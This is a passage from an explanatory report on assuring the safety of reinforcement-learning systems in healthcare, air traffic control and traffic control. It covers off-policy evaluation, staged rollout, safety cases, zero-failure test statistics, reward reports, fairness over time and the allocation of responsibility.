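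If a team has to use windows, it can at least vary their length. Sun and Tang trained policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours and tested each policy on records divided into the other window lengths. Policies with one-hour and two-hour windows did best overall when training used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour, though the pattern changed with the training method. These results are estimates from windowed records, so they don't establish that one hour is safe. The comparison is still useful because if a policy's advantage vanishes when the windows shrink from four hours to one, that advantage probably came from the windows.

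### Show experts the records that drive the estimate

An estimate that rests on ten patients depends heavily on those ten, and a doctor can read ten charts. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, worked out how to find the right ones. The influence of record j is the change in the estimate when the analyst deletes it:

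Iⱼ = V₋ⱼ − V

The method flags a record if deleting it changes the estimate by more than a set proportion, such as 5%. In the example with eight survivors out of ten, deleting a death raises the estimate from 80% to 89%, a relative change of 11%. Deleting a survivor lowers the estimate from 80% to 78%, a relative change of less than 3%. The method would therefore flag only the two deaths for an expert to see.

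What happens next depends on what the method finds:

- If it flags nothing, the estimate is at least stable.
- If it flags a record, an expert judges whether a patient like this would typically respond to the treatment in this way. If not, the team can correct or remove the record, or limit its conclusions to patients whose estimates don't depend on it.
- If a flagged record leads to a state in which no doctor took the action that the policy would take next, the data cannot support an evaluation, and no expert is needed to say so.

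Gottesman and colleagues tested this method on simulated cancer treatment, where they knew the right answers. In one case, the estimate was within 1% of the truth and the method flagged nothing. In another, the estimate was off by 38% and the method found a dead end of the kind just described. It also flagged records in two intermediate cases. A doctor would have recognised the flagged patients as typical in the case with an 8% error and as very unusual in the case with a 23% error.

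They then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on data from 346 real intensive-care stays. The method flagged six of the 6,863 steps. One of the six had a 29% influence on the estimate. It showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was awake and otherwise stable. An intensive-care doctor concluded that the drop was either a faulty reading or a harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the method no longer flagged the step.

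Another flagged patient deteriorated sharply but got no treatment until the following step. The doctor looked at the chart and suspected a wrong timestamp, the same kind of timing error that windows produce. Moving two fluid treatments back by one step removed the undue influence.

The method flags records whose deletion would noticeably change the estimate, so it works only if an error is concentrated in a few records. If time windows have reversed cause and effect in 70% of relevant pairs, deleting any one pair barely changes the estimate, and the method flags none of them. Reviewers who find a timestamp error in a flagged chart should therefore look for the same error in all the records. Experts may also explain away inconvenient records, so it would be safer not to tell them whether a correction raises or lowers the policy's score.

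### Moving a policy to another setting

Even an accurate estimate applies only to patients and practices like those in the records. Suppose a sepsis policy raises survival by 4 percentage points among severely ill patients and lowers it by 3 points among mildly ill ones. In an intensive-care unit where 80% of patients are severely ill, the average change in survival is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 points. In an emergency department where 20% are severely ill, the average change is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.6 points, so the same policy lowers survival.

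If the records identify severity, a team can do this calculation in advance by reweighting the records to match the new department. Reweighting can't account for situations that never occurred in the old department. Emergency patients may arrive before their blood test results are available, so the policy has to act without those readings. Staff may also have minutes instead of hours between decisions, and Frost and colleagues' experiment shows that a policy can perform badly when the timing is unfamiliar. The *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* review warns that estimates may not carry over to other places or to later practice, so a policy can go out of date even in the hospital where it was trained.

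A new site therefore needs its own evidence. It can collect much of this without risk to patients by running the policy silently on its own data.

### Release the policy in stages

A hospital can limit the harm from a bad policy by increasing the policy's influence gradually and deciding before each stage what would make it stop the rollout. The rules below are proposed for a dosing system, and their thresholds are starting points for each team to adjust to the harm at stake.

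| Stage | Effect on patients | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | None | The policy does worse than simulated usual care in any patient group, or fails when readings are late or missing |
| Historical records | None | The effective sample size is below 200, the advantage disappears with different time windows, or experts reject a record that moves the estimate by over 5% |
| Shadow mode | None, because staff on duty do not see the advice | Reviewers find a recommendation that would probably have caused serious harm and that the shield let through, or advice often arrives too late to use |
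| Supervised use | A doctor sees the advice and approves every dose | A recommendation contributes to a serious injury, or the system advises on patients outside its operating domain |
| Randomised trial | Some patients get care with the system and others without it | An interim analysis crosses a limit for harm, or shows that the trial has almost no chance of finding a benefit |

After stopping an evaluation, the team finds the cause and returns the policy to the earliest stage that could have revealed it. For example, a fault in handling missing readings sends the policy back to the simulator. The safety case has to show that the simulator resembles the ward closely enough for its results to be valid.

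An effective sample size of 200 is a lenient minimum. For a survival rate near 80%, it gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is wider than most plausible benefits. The historical stage can therefore rule out bad policies more easily than it can confirm good ones.

#### Shadow mode and XP1

The AI Clinician has followed a similar route. According to the registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, an earlier study, XP1, ran the system in shadow mode. The investigators showed off-duty intensive-care doctors its output for batches of pseudonymised patient data. They used the study to build a connection to live hospital records and to check the system's safety on current British patients. The safety check matters because the system had learned from American patients.

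Reviewing batches off duty protects patients completely, but it tests timing less well than a silent run on the ward. A dose that looks sensible in a review may be based on a blood test that was six hours old when the system used it.

No form of shadow mode can show what the recommended dose would have done. If the system recommends 400 ml of fluid but the doctor gives 100 ml and the patient recovers, nobody knows how the patient would have responded to 400 ml. On a power grid, by contrast, if a dispatcher leaves a breaker closed when the system silently recommended opening it, engineers can put the actual conditions into a power-flow calculation and see how opening it would have affected line 7.

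Hospitals have to rely on reviewers' judgement instead. To put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of dangerous recommendations below 1%, reviewers would have to examine about 367 recommendations without finding a dangerous one. Recommendations for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the 367 should come from different patients.

#### Supervised use and XP2

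In XP2, the AI Clinician is to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units across two NHS trusts. The study will involve an estimated 64 doctors and patients in total. The doctors must be senior, and the patients must be in the first 24 hours of sepsis, eligible for full treatment and likely to survive at least a day. XP2 is meant to test whether the system can work on a busy ward, ahead of a large randomised trial. As of February 2026, the registry entry still listed XP2 as "not yet enrolling" and contained no results from XP1 or XP2.

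The public registry does not yet have bedside results for the AI Clinician, the best-known RL system for sepsis. The simulated-ward experiments can't substitute for them, because the advice in those experiments did not come from the system.

A doctor's approval makes supervised use safer, but doctors in those experiments still let some unsafe doses through. The hospital should therefore keep the shield running at this stage and begin with patients for whom a moderate dosing error would be easy to reverse. It should also record the dose the doctor intended to give before seeing the system's advice. Without this record, investigators cannot tell whether a harmful dose came from the system or would have been given anyway.

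#### The randomised trial

With 64 participants, XP2 could reveal a display that freezes or advice that doctors find absurd, but not an improvement in survival. The registry entry puts sepsis deaths in the UK at 48,000 among 250,000 patients a year, or 19%. Suppose 20% of patients die with usual care, and the system would reduce this to 17%. By the same formula as for the dispatchers' test, each arm needs

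n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) / (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,600

The trial may have to be larger still. A doctor who has learned from the system to give less fluid will probably do so for patients in the other arm too, which makes the arms more alike. Randomising whole wards avoids this, but patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so their outcomes are correlated. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as many patients.

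An independent committee should review the results during the trial, at times fixed in advance. Five looks at the usual 5% threshold would raise the chance of a false finding to about 14%, so statisticians set a stricter threshold for each early look. The committee can reasonably use a less strict threshold for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. Patients may die if it lets a harmful system continue, whereas if it stops a good one by mistake, the hospital loses time but can run another trial.

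## Build the safety case

By the end of a dosing policy's trials, its developers have simulator results, estimates from old records, reviewers' comments and a specification for the shield. An assessor given only these reports has to work out alone what they prove. A safety case states what the developers claim about safety, for which use and in which setting, and explains how each piece of evidence supports the claim.

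### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of argument from seven elements. The examples below apply them to the grid dispatcher's system.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The system is acceptably safe for handling line overloads |
| Context | Trained dispatchers, this network, winds below 90 km/h |
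| Strategy | Argue separately about the shield, the policy and the dispatcher |
| Property claim | The shield blocks every action with more than a 5% risk of a power cut |
| Evidence | The shield's risk estimates for five years of storms, compared with the lines that actually failed |
| Assumption | A new weather forecast arrives at least once an hour |
| Justification | Why the limit is 5% and not 1% |

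A developer might instead offer a log in which the shield blocked every action that it rated above 5%. The log shows that the software works as designed, but it supports the property claim only if the ratings are correct, which needs separate evidence. Gaps like this are easier to notice in a written argument than in a stack of reports.

Evidence can also be true but weak. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a claim that a system is robust. The argument is that its training included simulated harsh conditions, and the evidence is that this training took place. An assessor would still want to know whether the training made the system robust.

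### Why methods for supervised learning fall short

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, presents the best-known method for building a safety case around machine learning. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so a requirement can apply to a single output. For example, the box a vision system draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. The team collects separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. A detector that passes on the verification images will probably do well on similar images in service.

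An RL agent that trains in a simulator has no fixed dataset to inspect, because it generates its experience during training. The policy also affects which situations the agent encounters. If testers recorded road conditions with a vehicle that always took the ring road, the recordings contain no icy bridges. A vehicle whose new policy prefers the short road, which crosses a bridge, will meet ice on its first cold day. Testers also cannot label each action safe or unsafe on its own, because the danger of taking the short road depends on how the vehicle later crosses the bridge. A safety requirement therefore has to cover the whole sequence of actions.

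### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the York method to these conditions in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and called the result AMLAS-RL. Each stage also produces its own part of the argument.

| Stage | Output | Change for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the RL component | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can build and test | They describe behaviour over time, and engineers mark those that conflict with the agent's task |
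| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, and plans for training, internal testing and verification | The three plans replace the three datasets |
| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Results and a log from an independent team | Tests look beyond the reward, including for ways in which the agent exploits it |
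| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log records sequences of states, not just single outputs |

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The third stage changes most for reinforcement learning, because York's four tests of a dataset apply to whatever generates the agent's experience. A simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and present inputs as the real sensors would (relevance). The training plan has to expose the agent to rare situations often enough (balance). The verification team writes its own plan and does not show it to the developers, who could otherwise tune the policy to pass its tests.

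The simulator therefore needs a safety argument too. Keane and colleagues are writing one for a simulation of the airspace over England that researchers use to train air traffic agents. The argument covers, in order, the flight data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the agents, and each step relies on the one before. So far they have listed the evidence needed to show that the simulator is good enough, but they don't yet claim that it is. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, where they replayed trainee controllers' exercises in the simulator. In each of three exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths, which is half the minimum separation between aircraft.

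### From hazards to test results

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the stages on a small simulated delivery robot. The robot has enough energy for 250 time steps, in which it has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. Everything starts in a random position.

The team began with a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways in which a system could depart from its intended operation. It found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones put the cargo at substantial risk. A collision endangers people indirectly, because somebody has to go and recover the damaged robot. The customer's need for a 60% success rate completed the list:

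- SR1: the robot reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The developers rewarded the robot for getting closer to the goal, with a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a large one for a collision. They tested the trained policy on 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the robot started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 runs to estimate a simplified probability model of the robot's behaviour, and used software to check that model against the requirements.

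| | Limit | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The robot appears to pass until it starts near the obstacle, where it fails SR1 and SR2. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The policy would have passed the developers' own tests, which is a good reason to have a second team test it using a secret plan.

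Some of the passes are also weaker than they look. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the 95% confidence interval for SR1 runs from about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. If the true rate is 60.2%, the team would need roughly 160,000 missions to show that it exceeds 60%, and training a better policy would take less work. SR2 limits every mission, but the table reports averages. If 80 missions in 100 spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other 20 spent 60, the average would be 16, which is under the limit, even though one mission in five spent three times the limit. For starts near the obstacle, the collision rate of 7.6% is under the limit, but its upper 95% confidence bound is about 11%.

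The paper also contains errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would have to catch. The printed formulas for the software check swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided", so the check as written requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the robot for crashing. The results suggest that the team ran the intended versions, but an outsider must be able to confirm that from a safety case.

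### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose testers run the robot n times without a collision. If the true probability of a collision were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the probability is below p at 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, this gives −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so 29 clean runs are enough. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p.

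| Claim: collision probability below | Runs needed with no collision | Runs needed if the plan allows one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

These limits are one-sided because a lower true probability is not a problem. The two-sided intervals used earlier for dangerous dose recommendations are stricter and would require 36 clean runs instead of 29.

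As in a trial with operators, testers have to fix the plan, and therefore which column of the table applies, before they start. One failure can reduce confidence more than the table suggests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) models a cautious assessor who reaches 95% confidence and then sees a failure. Under one of its four sets of assumptions, no number of further runs without a failure restores that confidence.

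The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that runs are independent, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. Three thousand crossings on the same cold night are not independent, so they count as fewer than 3,000 runs. The runs must also reflect the conditions the system will meet in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of conditions in the operating domain. Even when they do, an overall figure can hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. If 2% of missions start near the obstacle, 3,000 clean missions include only about 60 such starts, so the collision rate for those starts could still be nearly 5%.

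Testers can search for faults by starting the robot in awkward places, as the verification team did. This is the better way to find them, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003 when the limit is 0.001. If the estimate comes from three failures in 1,000 runs, a program whose true failure rate is exactly 0.001 would fail at least three times in about 8% of such tests. A safety case needs both tests that search for faults and tests that estimate how often they occur, and should not add their results together.

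### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Before AMLAS-RL existed, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out a similar exercise for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four clear cases of giving too much or too little treatment, then counted how often these arose among 984,269 data points from intensive care.

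| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in the body, but no fluid given | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid in the body, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

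Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. It did better than doctors on three hazards, and on hazard C the difference was not statistically significant.

The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, a value they found by trial and error, and retrained the system. The number of hazardous choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Some fall was inevitable because the new reward deducts points for hazards. All three values are off-policy estimates, with the weaknesses already described.

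Nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remained, because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. A shield could cap the doses in B and D. But in A and C the hazard is too little treatment, so a shield would have to order treatment, and some of those patients may have had good reason to go without it. To see when doctors made these choices, the researchers trained a separate model to predict them and scored its inputs with Shapley values. In hazard A, the untreated patients tended to have milder organ failure, so doctors may have knowingly tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Other records probably came from patients at the end of life.

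The study therefore supports only the claim that, in these records, the retrained system would have made four named choices less often than doctors did. It doesn't establish that the system is safer than a doctor. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and they left testing in real use to future work.

### Arguing that an air traffic agent is explainable

The top claim of an assurance case can be about explainability rather than safety. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a worked example from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a hypothetical trial in which an RL agent recommends turns and climbs to the controller of one sector. The top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable to the degree necessary for controllers to supervise it, engineers to oversee its development and regulators to evaluate it. Nobody can test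 "the degree necessary" until each group has a task and a pass mark, so the case needs an explanation requirement for each group.

In this example, the safety case could include four lines of argument. The first, mainly for engineers and regulators, breaks the reward into its parts (staying on route, keeping aircraft apart and limiting the number of instructions) and shows how their weights affect the agent's behaviour. The second is that explanations help controllers without overloading them, supported by workload measurements and by response times with and without explanations. The third sets out the conditions in which the agent performs well and how the trial is monitored for unfamiliar traffic. The fourth covers governance, such as who may halt the trial.

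Only the first two are about explanation. Monitoring and governance are valuable because they limit the harm when nobody understands the agent, but an assessor should not accept them as proof that anyone understands it. A simpler example from the Alan Turing Institute has a related weakness. It supports a claim of interpretability with details of user training, the model's architecture and documentation. These details show that users have training and documentation available, but not that any user can predict what the system will do.

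The imagined trial also assumes that the agent has passed an assessment based on the course for trainee controllers. In reality, Carvell and colleagues have reported results for two agents, neither of which uses RL, and both failed on safety. The better one, which follows hand-written rules, never let two aircraft get too close in its second round of three half-hour exercises, so a count of near misses would have wrongly supported the claim that it was safe. Instructors still recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers must leave aircraft on paths that stay safe even if no further instruction follows, but this agent sometimes relied on being able to correct the paths later.

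The RL agent behind the example is at an earlier stage. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained it to steer two aircraft at the same altitude. The aircraft came too close to each other once in 100 simulated episodes. By the same reasoning as for the robot, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%. The agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per episode, although its training rewarded it for staying below 30 per aircraft.

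### Which claims an explanation can support

| Claim | Can an explanation support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operators catch wrong advice in time | Yes | A trial with real operators and realistic errors |
| The policy responds to other aircraft, not to an irrelevant input | Yes, if it is faithful | Tests that change the inputs in realistic ways |
| The policy never takes a given action in given states | Yes, if the explanation is the policy itself, such as a tree that controls the equipment | A check by software of every branch |
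| The reward has the right priorities | It can reveal the priorities but not justify them | Agreement from operators and the people affected |
| The collision probability is below 0.001 | No | About 3,000 clean, independent, representative runs |
| The doses save lives | No | A randomised trial |

For opaque policies, the weak point is whether an explanation is faithful to the policy. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but that there were still no concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. Faithfulness tests now provide error rates for some explanation methods, and a safety case that relies on an explanation should state the error rate of the method used.

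The Turing example raises the question of whether an agent that performs well should count as safe if its developers can't fully explain its recommendations. The answer depends on what stops its mistakes from causing harm. The boiler described earlier is safe without an explanation because it has a mechanical cut-off. Hawkins and colleagues likewise accept interpretability as a safety requirement only where it has a clear link to safety outcomes. This link is clearest when the safety case counts a person as a safeguard.

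In the air traffic trial, that person is the controller. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is unsafe, and the safety case claims that at most one in 10,000 leads to an unsafe instruction. The controller then has to catch at least 99% of the unsafe ones. Doctors in the sepsis simulation said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses, and at that rate about one recommendation in 590 would lead to an unsafe instruction. To support the 99% figure at 95% confidence, controllers would have to catch 299 independent unsafe recommendations in a row, with the explanation on the screen and the traffic at its normal pace.

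## Assign responsibility and monitor the system in service

If a safety case relies on a human controller to catch 99% of unsafe recommendations, the controller is the obvious person to blame when one gets through. But other people decided what the system should aim for, where to use it and how long the controller has to check its advice. The organisation deploying the system needs to settle who is responsible for each of these decisions before anything goes wrong. It also has to monitor the system in service, because both the policy and its environment will change.

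### The reward decides whose interests count

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the risks of RL begin when somebody specifies the task. In other kinds of machine learning, the main risk comes later, from a bad output such as an unfair decision.

Suppose a company's delivery vehicles make 1,000 trips a day and can either take a shortcut through Mill Street, where people live, or stay on the main road. The shortcut takes 8 minutes, and vehicles using it injure a pedestrian once in 100,000 trips. The main road takes 12 minutes, and vehicles using it injure a pedestrian once in a million trips. The reward is −1 for each minute, minus a penalty for each injury.

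| Penalty for an injury | Value of shortcut | Value of main road | Customers wait | Injuries expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | −12.0 | −12.4 | 8 minutes | 3.7 in Mill Street |
| 500,000 | −13.0 | −12.5 | 12 minutes | 0.4 on the main road |

With the lower penalty, the policy takes the shortcut, which saves customers four minutes, but the residents of Mill Street, who may never order anything, suffer the injuries. With the higher penalty, customers wait longer and the remaining risk moves to pedestrians on the main road. An engineer who adjusts the penalty until deliveries look punctual has chosen between these groups, perhaps without noticing.

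Hospitals face similar choices. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a reward for short stays can favour sending patients home too early. Zhao advises developers to record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and to test how the policy changes with the reward weights. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the team has found a problem with its specification. In the routing example, raising the penalty by a quarter reverses the route.

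When people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao prefers to show them the range of achievable outcomes rather than one weighted total. Zhao also warns against expressing strict clinical exclusions only as large penalties, which is another reason to enforce those exclusions with a shield.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that reward design often "amounts to a political decision". They propose that developers record the decision in a document and keep the document up to date while the system is in use. In one hypothetical example, an RL controller smooths stop-and-go traffic at a motorway exit in Oakland, California, by recommending lanes and acceleration to connected self-driving cars, which then steady the traffic around them.

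| Section | What it records | Entry in the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who is responsible for the system, its dates and a contact | Caltrans, the state transport department, runs it |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, measures inside and outside the reward, and known failures | Officials also track how many vehicles leave the road per hour |
| Institutional interface | Affected groups, explanations and ways to contest decisions | Oakland and Berkeley can contest performance every six weeks |
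| Implementation | The reward formula, inputs, algorithm, data and limitations | Caltrans retrains the policy every six weeks |
| Evaluation | Tests, how far they apply in service, and required standards | The standard is average traffic before the system existed |
| System maintenance | Review dates, events that prompt an early review, and a changelog | A collision or near miss prompts a review |

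The reward in the example is

r = v\* − |v\* − v| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v is the speed of the traffic, v\* is the target speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between connected car i and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two connected cars follow only half a second behind other vehicles, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 19.9. Both cars' tailgating together costs as much as slowing the traffic by 0.1 metres per second. A city official could reasonably object to that exchange rate, and can do so because the formula is on paper. Nothing in the formula covers the surrounding streets.

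According to the changelog, the system goes into service in January 2021 and does worse than the simulator predicted. In February, engineers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the policy. On 1 April, Caltrans tells the cities that the controller behaves differently around diesel vehicles, and officials start measuring diesel traffic separately. In May, they notice that significantly fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit but change nothing. By 12 June, residents near Emeryville, a neighbouring city, are complaining about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the changelog, trace the problem to the controller and set up a task force.

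The log helped them find the cause quickly, but it had contained the warning for ten weeks while the controller kept running. Emeryville also had no seat at the meetings held every six weeks, so the people who were harmed had no formal way to contest the harm. Gilbert and colleagues invented this example to illustrate their method, so it cannot show that the method works, but the delay is realistic.

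#### Adoption and the limits of documents

Evidence of adoption comes mainly from teaching, where Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces students to the idea. The Reward Reports project's page offers a template and lists no organisation that has adopted it, though companies could be keeping such reports privately. Gilbert and colleagues compiled a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, with help from its designers. As of January 2023, Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot, and the designers had not specified what event would prompt a review.

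Critics doubt that AI documentation in general changes what organisations do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that uneven content and quality limit its value for reducing risk. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reports that staff give documentation low priority when their employer does not reward it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), about Canada's public register of AI systems, cites research on ethics charters which found that voluntary disclosure gave the appearance of accountability without any way to enforce it.

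The objection is valid but incomplete. A document constrains conduct only if someone outside the development team can act on it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore propose making Reward Reports part of external oversight, so that third parties can audit design choices and challenge them in court. An organisation can also write the constraint into the report itself. The traffic report could have stated that if diesel traffic at the exit fell by 20%, Caltrans would switch the controller off until every affected city agreed to restart it. Officials would then have had to justify keeping the controller on after such a fall.

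### Fairness over time

A policy can apply the same rule to everyone at every step and still widen disparities between groups. Zhao describes how giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit the system observes in that group, which then seems to justify giving the group even less.

Suppose a health service has 100 nurse visits a month for two districts with equal needs. For historical reasons, the north starts with 60 visits and the south with 40. Each month, the policy divides the visits in proportion to the benefit recorded in each district the month before. Regular follow-up makes every visit more effective, so the benefit per visit is proportional to the number of visits a district gets, and the district's total benefit is proportional to the square of that number.

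| Month | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 |

An auditor who checked any one month would find the same formula applied to both districts. Splitting the visits equally would stop the spiral, but if years of neglect had left people in the south sicker, equal visits could still leave them less healthy than people in the other district. Zhao points out that equal actions, equal opportunities, equal benefits and equal health require different policies when resources are scarce. The Reward Report should name whoever chose among these goals.

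In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) measured disparities for an RL policy that advises care teams for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The policy chooses among nine kinds of help, such as housing assistance or support with a chronic illness, and is rewarded mainly for avoiding emergency visits and hospital stays. The researchers defined disparity as the largest gap in error rates between groups. For race and ethnicity, the disparity was 5.6% under the policy and 8.9% under existing practice.

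That is an improvement, but 5.6% is still above the 5% that the researchers set as acceptable. The estimates come from a simulation based on past records, and the researchers work for the company whose care programme they studied. Asian patients made up 1% of the whole sample, so the test set of 318 patients probably included about three, too few to reveal a disparity. The policy also recommended food assistance for 1% of patients, compared with 9% under existing practice. If hunger harms people in ways that do not soon bring them to hospital, neither the reward nor a fairness measure based on hospital visits would reflect that harm.

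Basu and colleagues acknowledge that only a longer study could show whether disparities stay lower, and they recommend checking fairness every quarter. Those checks should cover each group's total outcomes since launch as well as the latest quarter's decisions, and include outcomes the reward leaves out.

### Who answers for a harmful action

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. A person who lost control through recklessness, or was ignorant through negligence, is still responsible. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) applies these conditions to the AI Clinician, but does not address legal liability.

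The doctor decides the final dose, but cannot change how the system arrives at its recommendation and may not be able to find out. The developers control the software, but cannot write everything a doctor would want into it. For example, the system cannot account for fluid losses that nobody records electronically, so it might recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. Safety engineers have only a limited specification, so they cannot fully assess the risk in every clinical situation. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody robustly meets both conditions. They want developers and safety engineers included when people judge who is accountable for harm, and they think the traditional idea of responsibility needs revising.

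Habli and colleagues argue that calling the system advisory does not avoid the problem. A doctor must then either work out the best treatment independently, in which case the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly, in which case the doctor has even less control and understanding.

The dilemma is slightly overstated, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding one. A doctor can see in seconds that a patient has too much fluid in their body, and a dispatcher can compare three forecasts in less time than it takes to devise three plans. An actionable explanation is valuable largely because it allows such checks. But people can only catch errors they can see, and the unsafe doses in the sepsis simulation were all extreme, which makes them easier to notice than subtler errors would be.

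#### Can an operator answer for advice they cannot judge?

Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory's analyser works, and patients still hold them responsible for the treatment that follows. Responsibility therefore cannot require understanding the mechanism. But a doctor knows roughly how often the test is wrong and can repeat it if the result looks odd. If a hospital had similar evidence about a dosing policy, patients could fairly hold its doctors responsible for using the policy within the limits of that evidence.

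Without such evidence or any means of checking the system's advice, a doctor can only guess whether to follow it. The hospital put the doctor in that position, so the hospital should be responsible for a bad outcome, even if the doctor signed for each dose. The same applies if the doctor could have checked the advice but the hospital's staffing left no time.

It is more useful to divide responsibility by decision than to look for one person who controlled everything:

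| Who | Answers for | Would not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and safety engineers | The reward, the inputs, the tests and disclosure of known faults | Use outside the stated operating domain, if they stated it clearly |
| Deploying organisation | Where the system is used, its limits, training, staffing, monitoring and compensation | Faults that the designers concealed and reasonable checks would have missed |
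| Operator | Using the system as trained, heeding visible warnings and reporting faults | Errors that nobody could detect from the screen and surroundings in the time available |

Suppose the grid dispatcher accepts the recommendation to open the breaker, a storm brings down Eastfield's only remaining line, and 8,000 customers lose power. The designers left that risk out of the reward, and the grid company accepted the omission. If the screen showed a warning about the omission and the dispatcher had seen the storm forecast, the dispatcher shares responsibility. If the forecast went to a different desk, the company is responsible for the dispatcher not seeing it. Either way, customers should be able to complain to the company and get compensation without first working out who made which mistake.

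### Monitor the system after release

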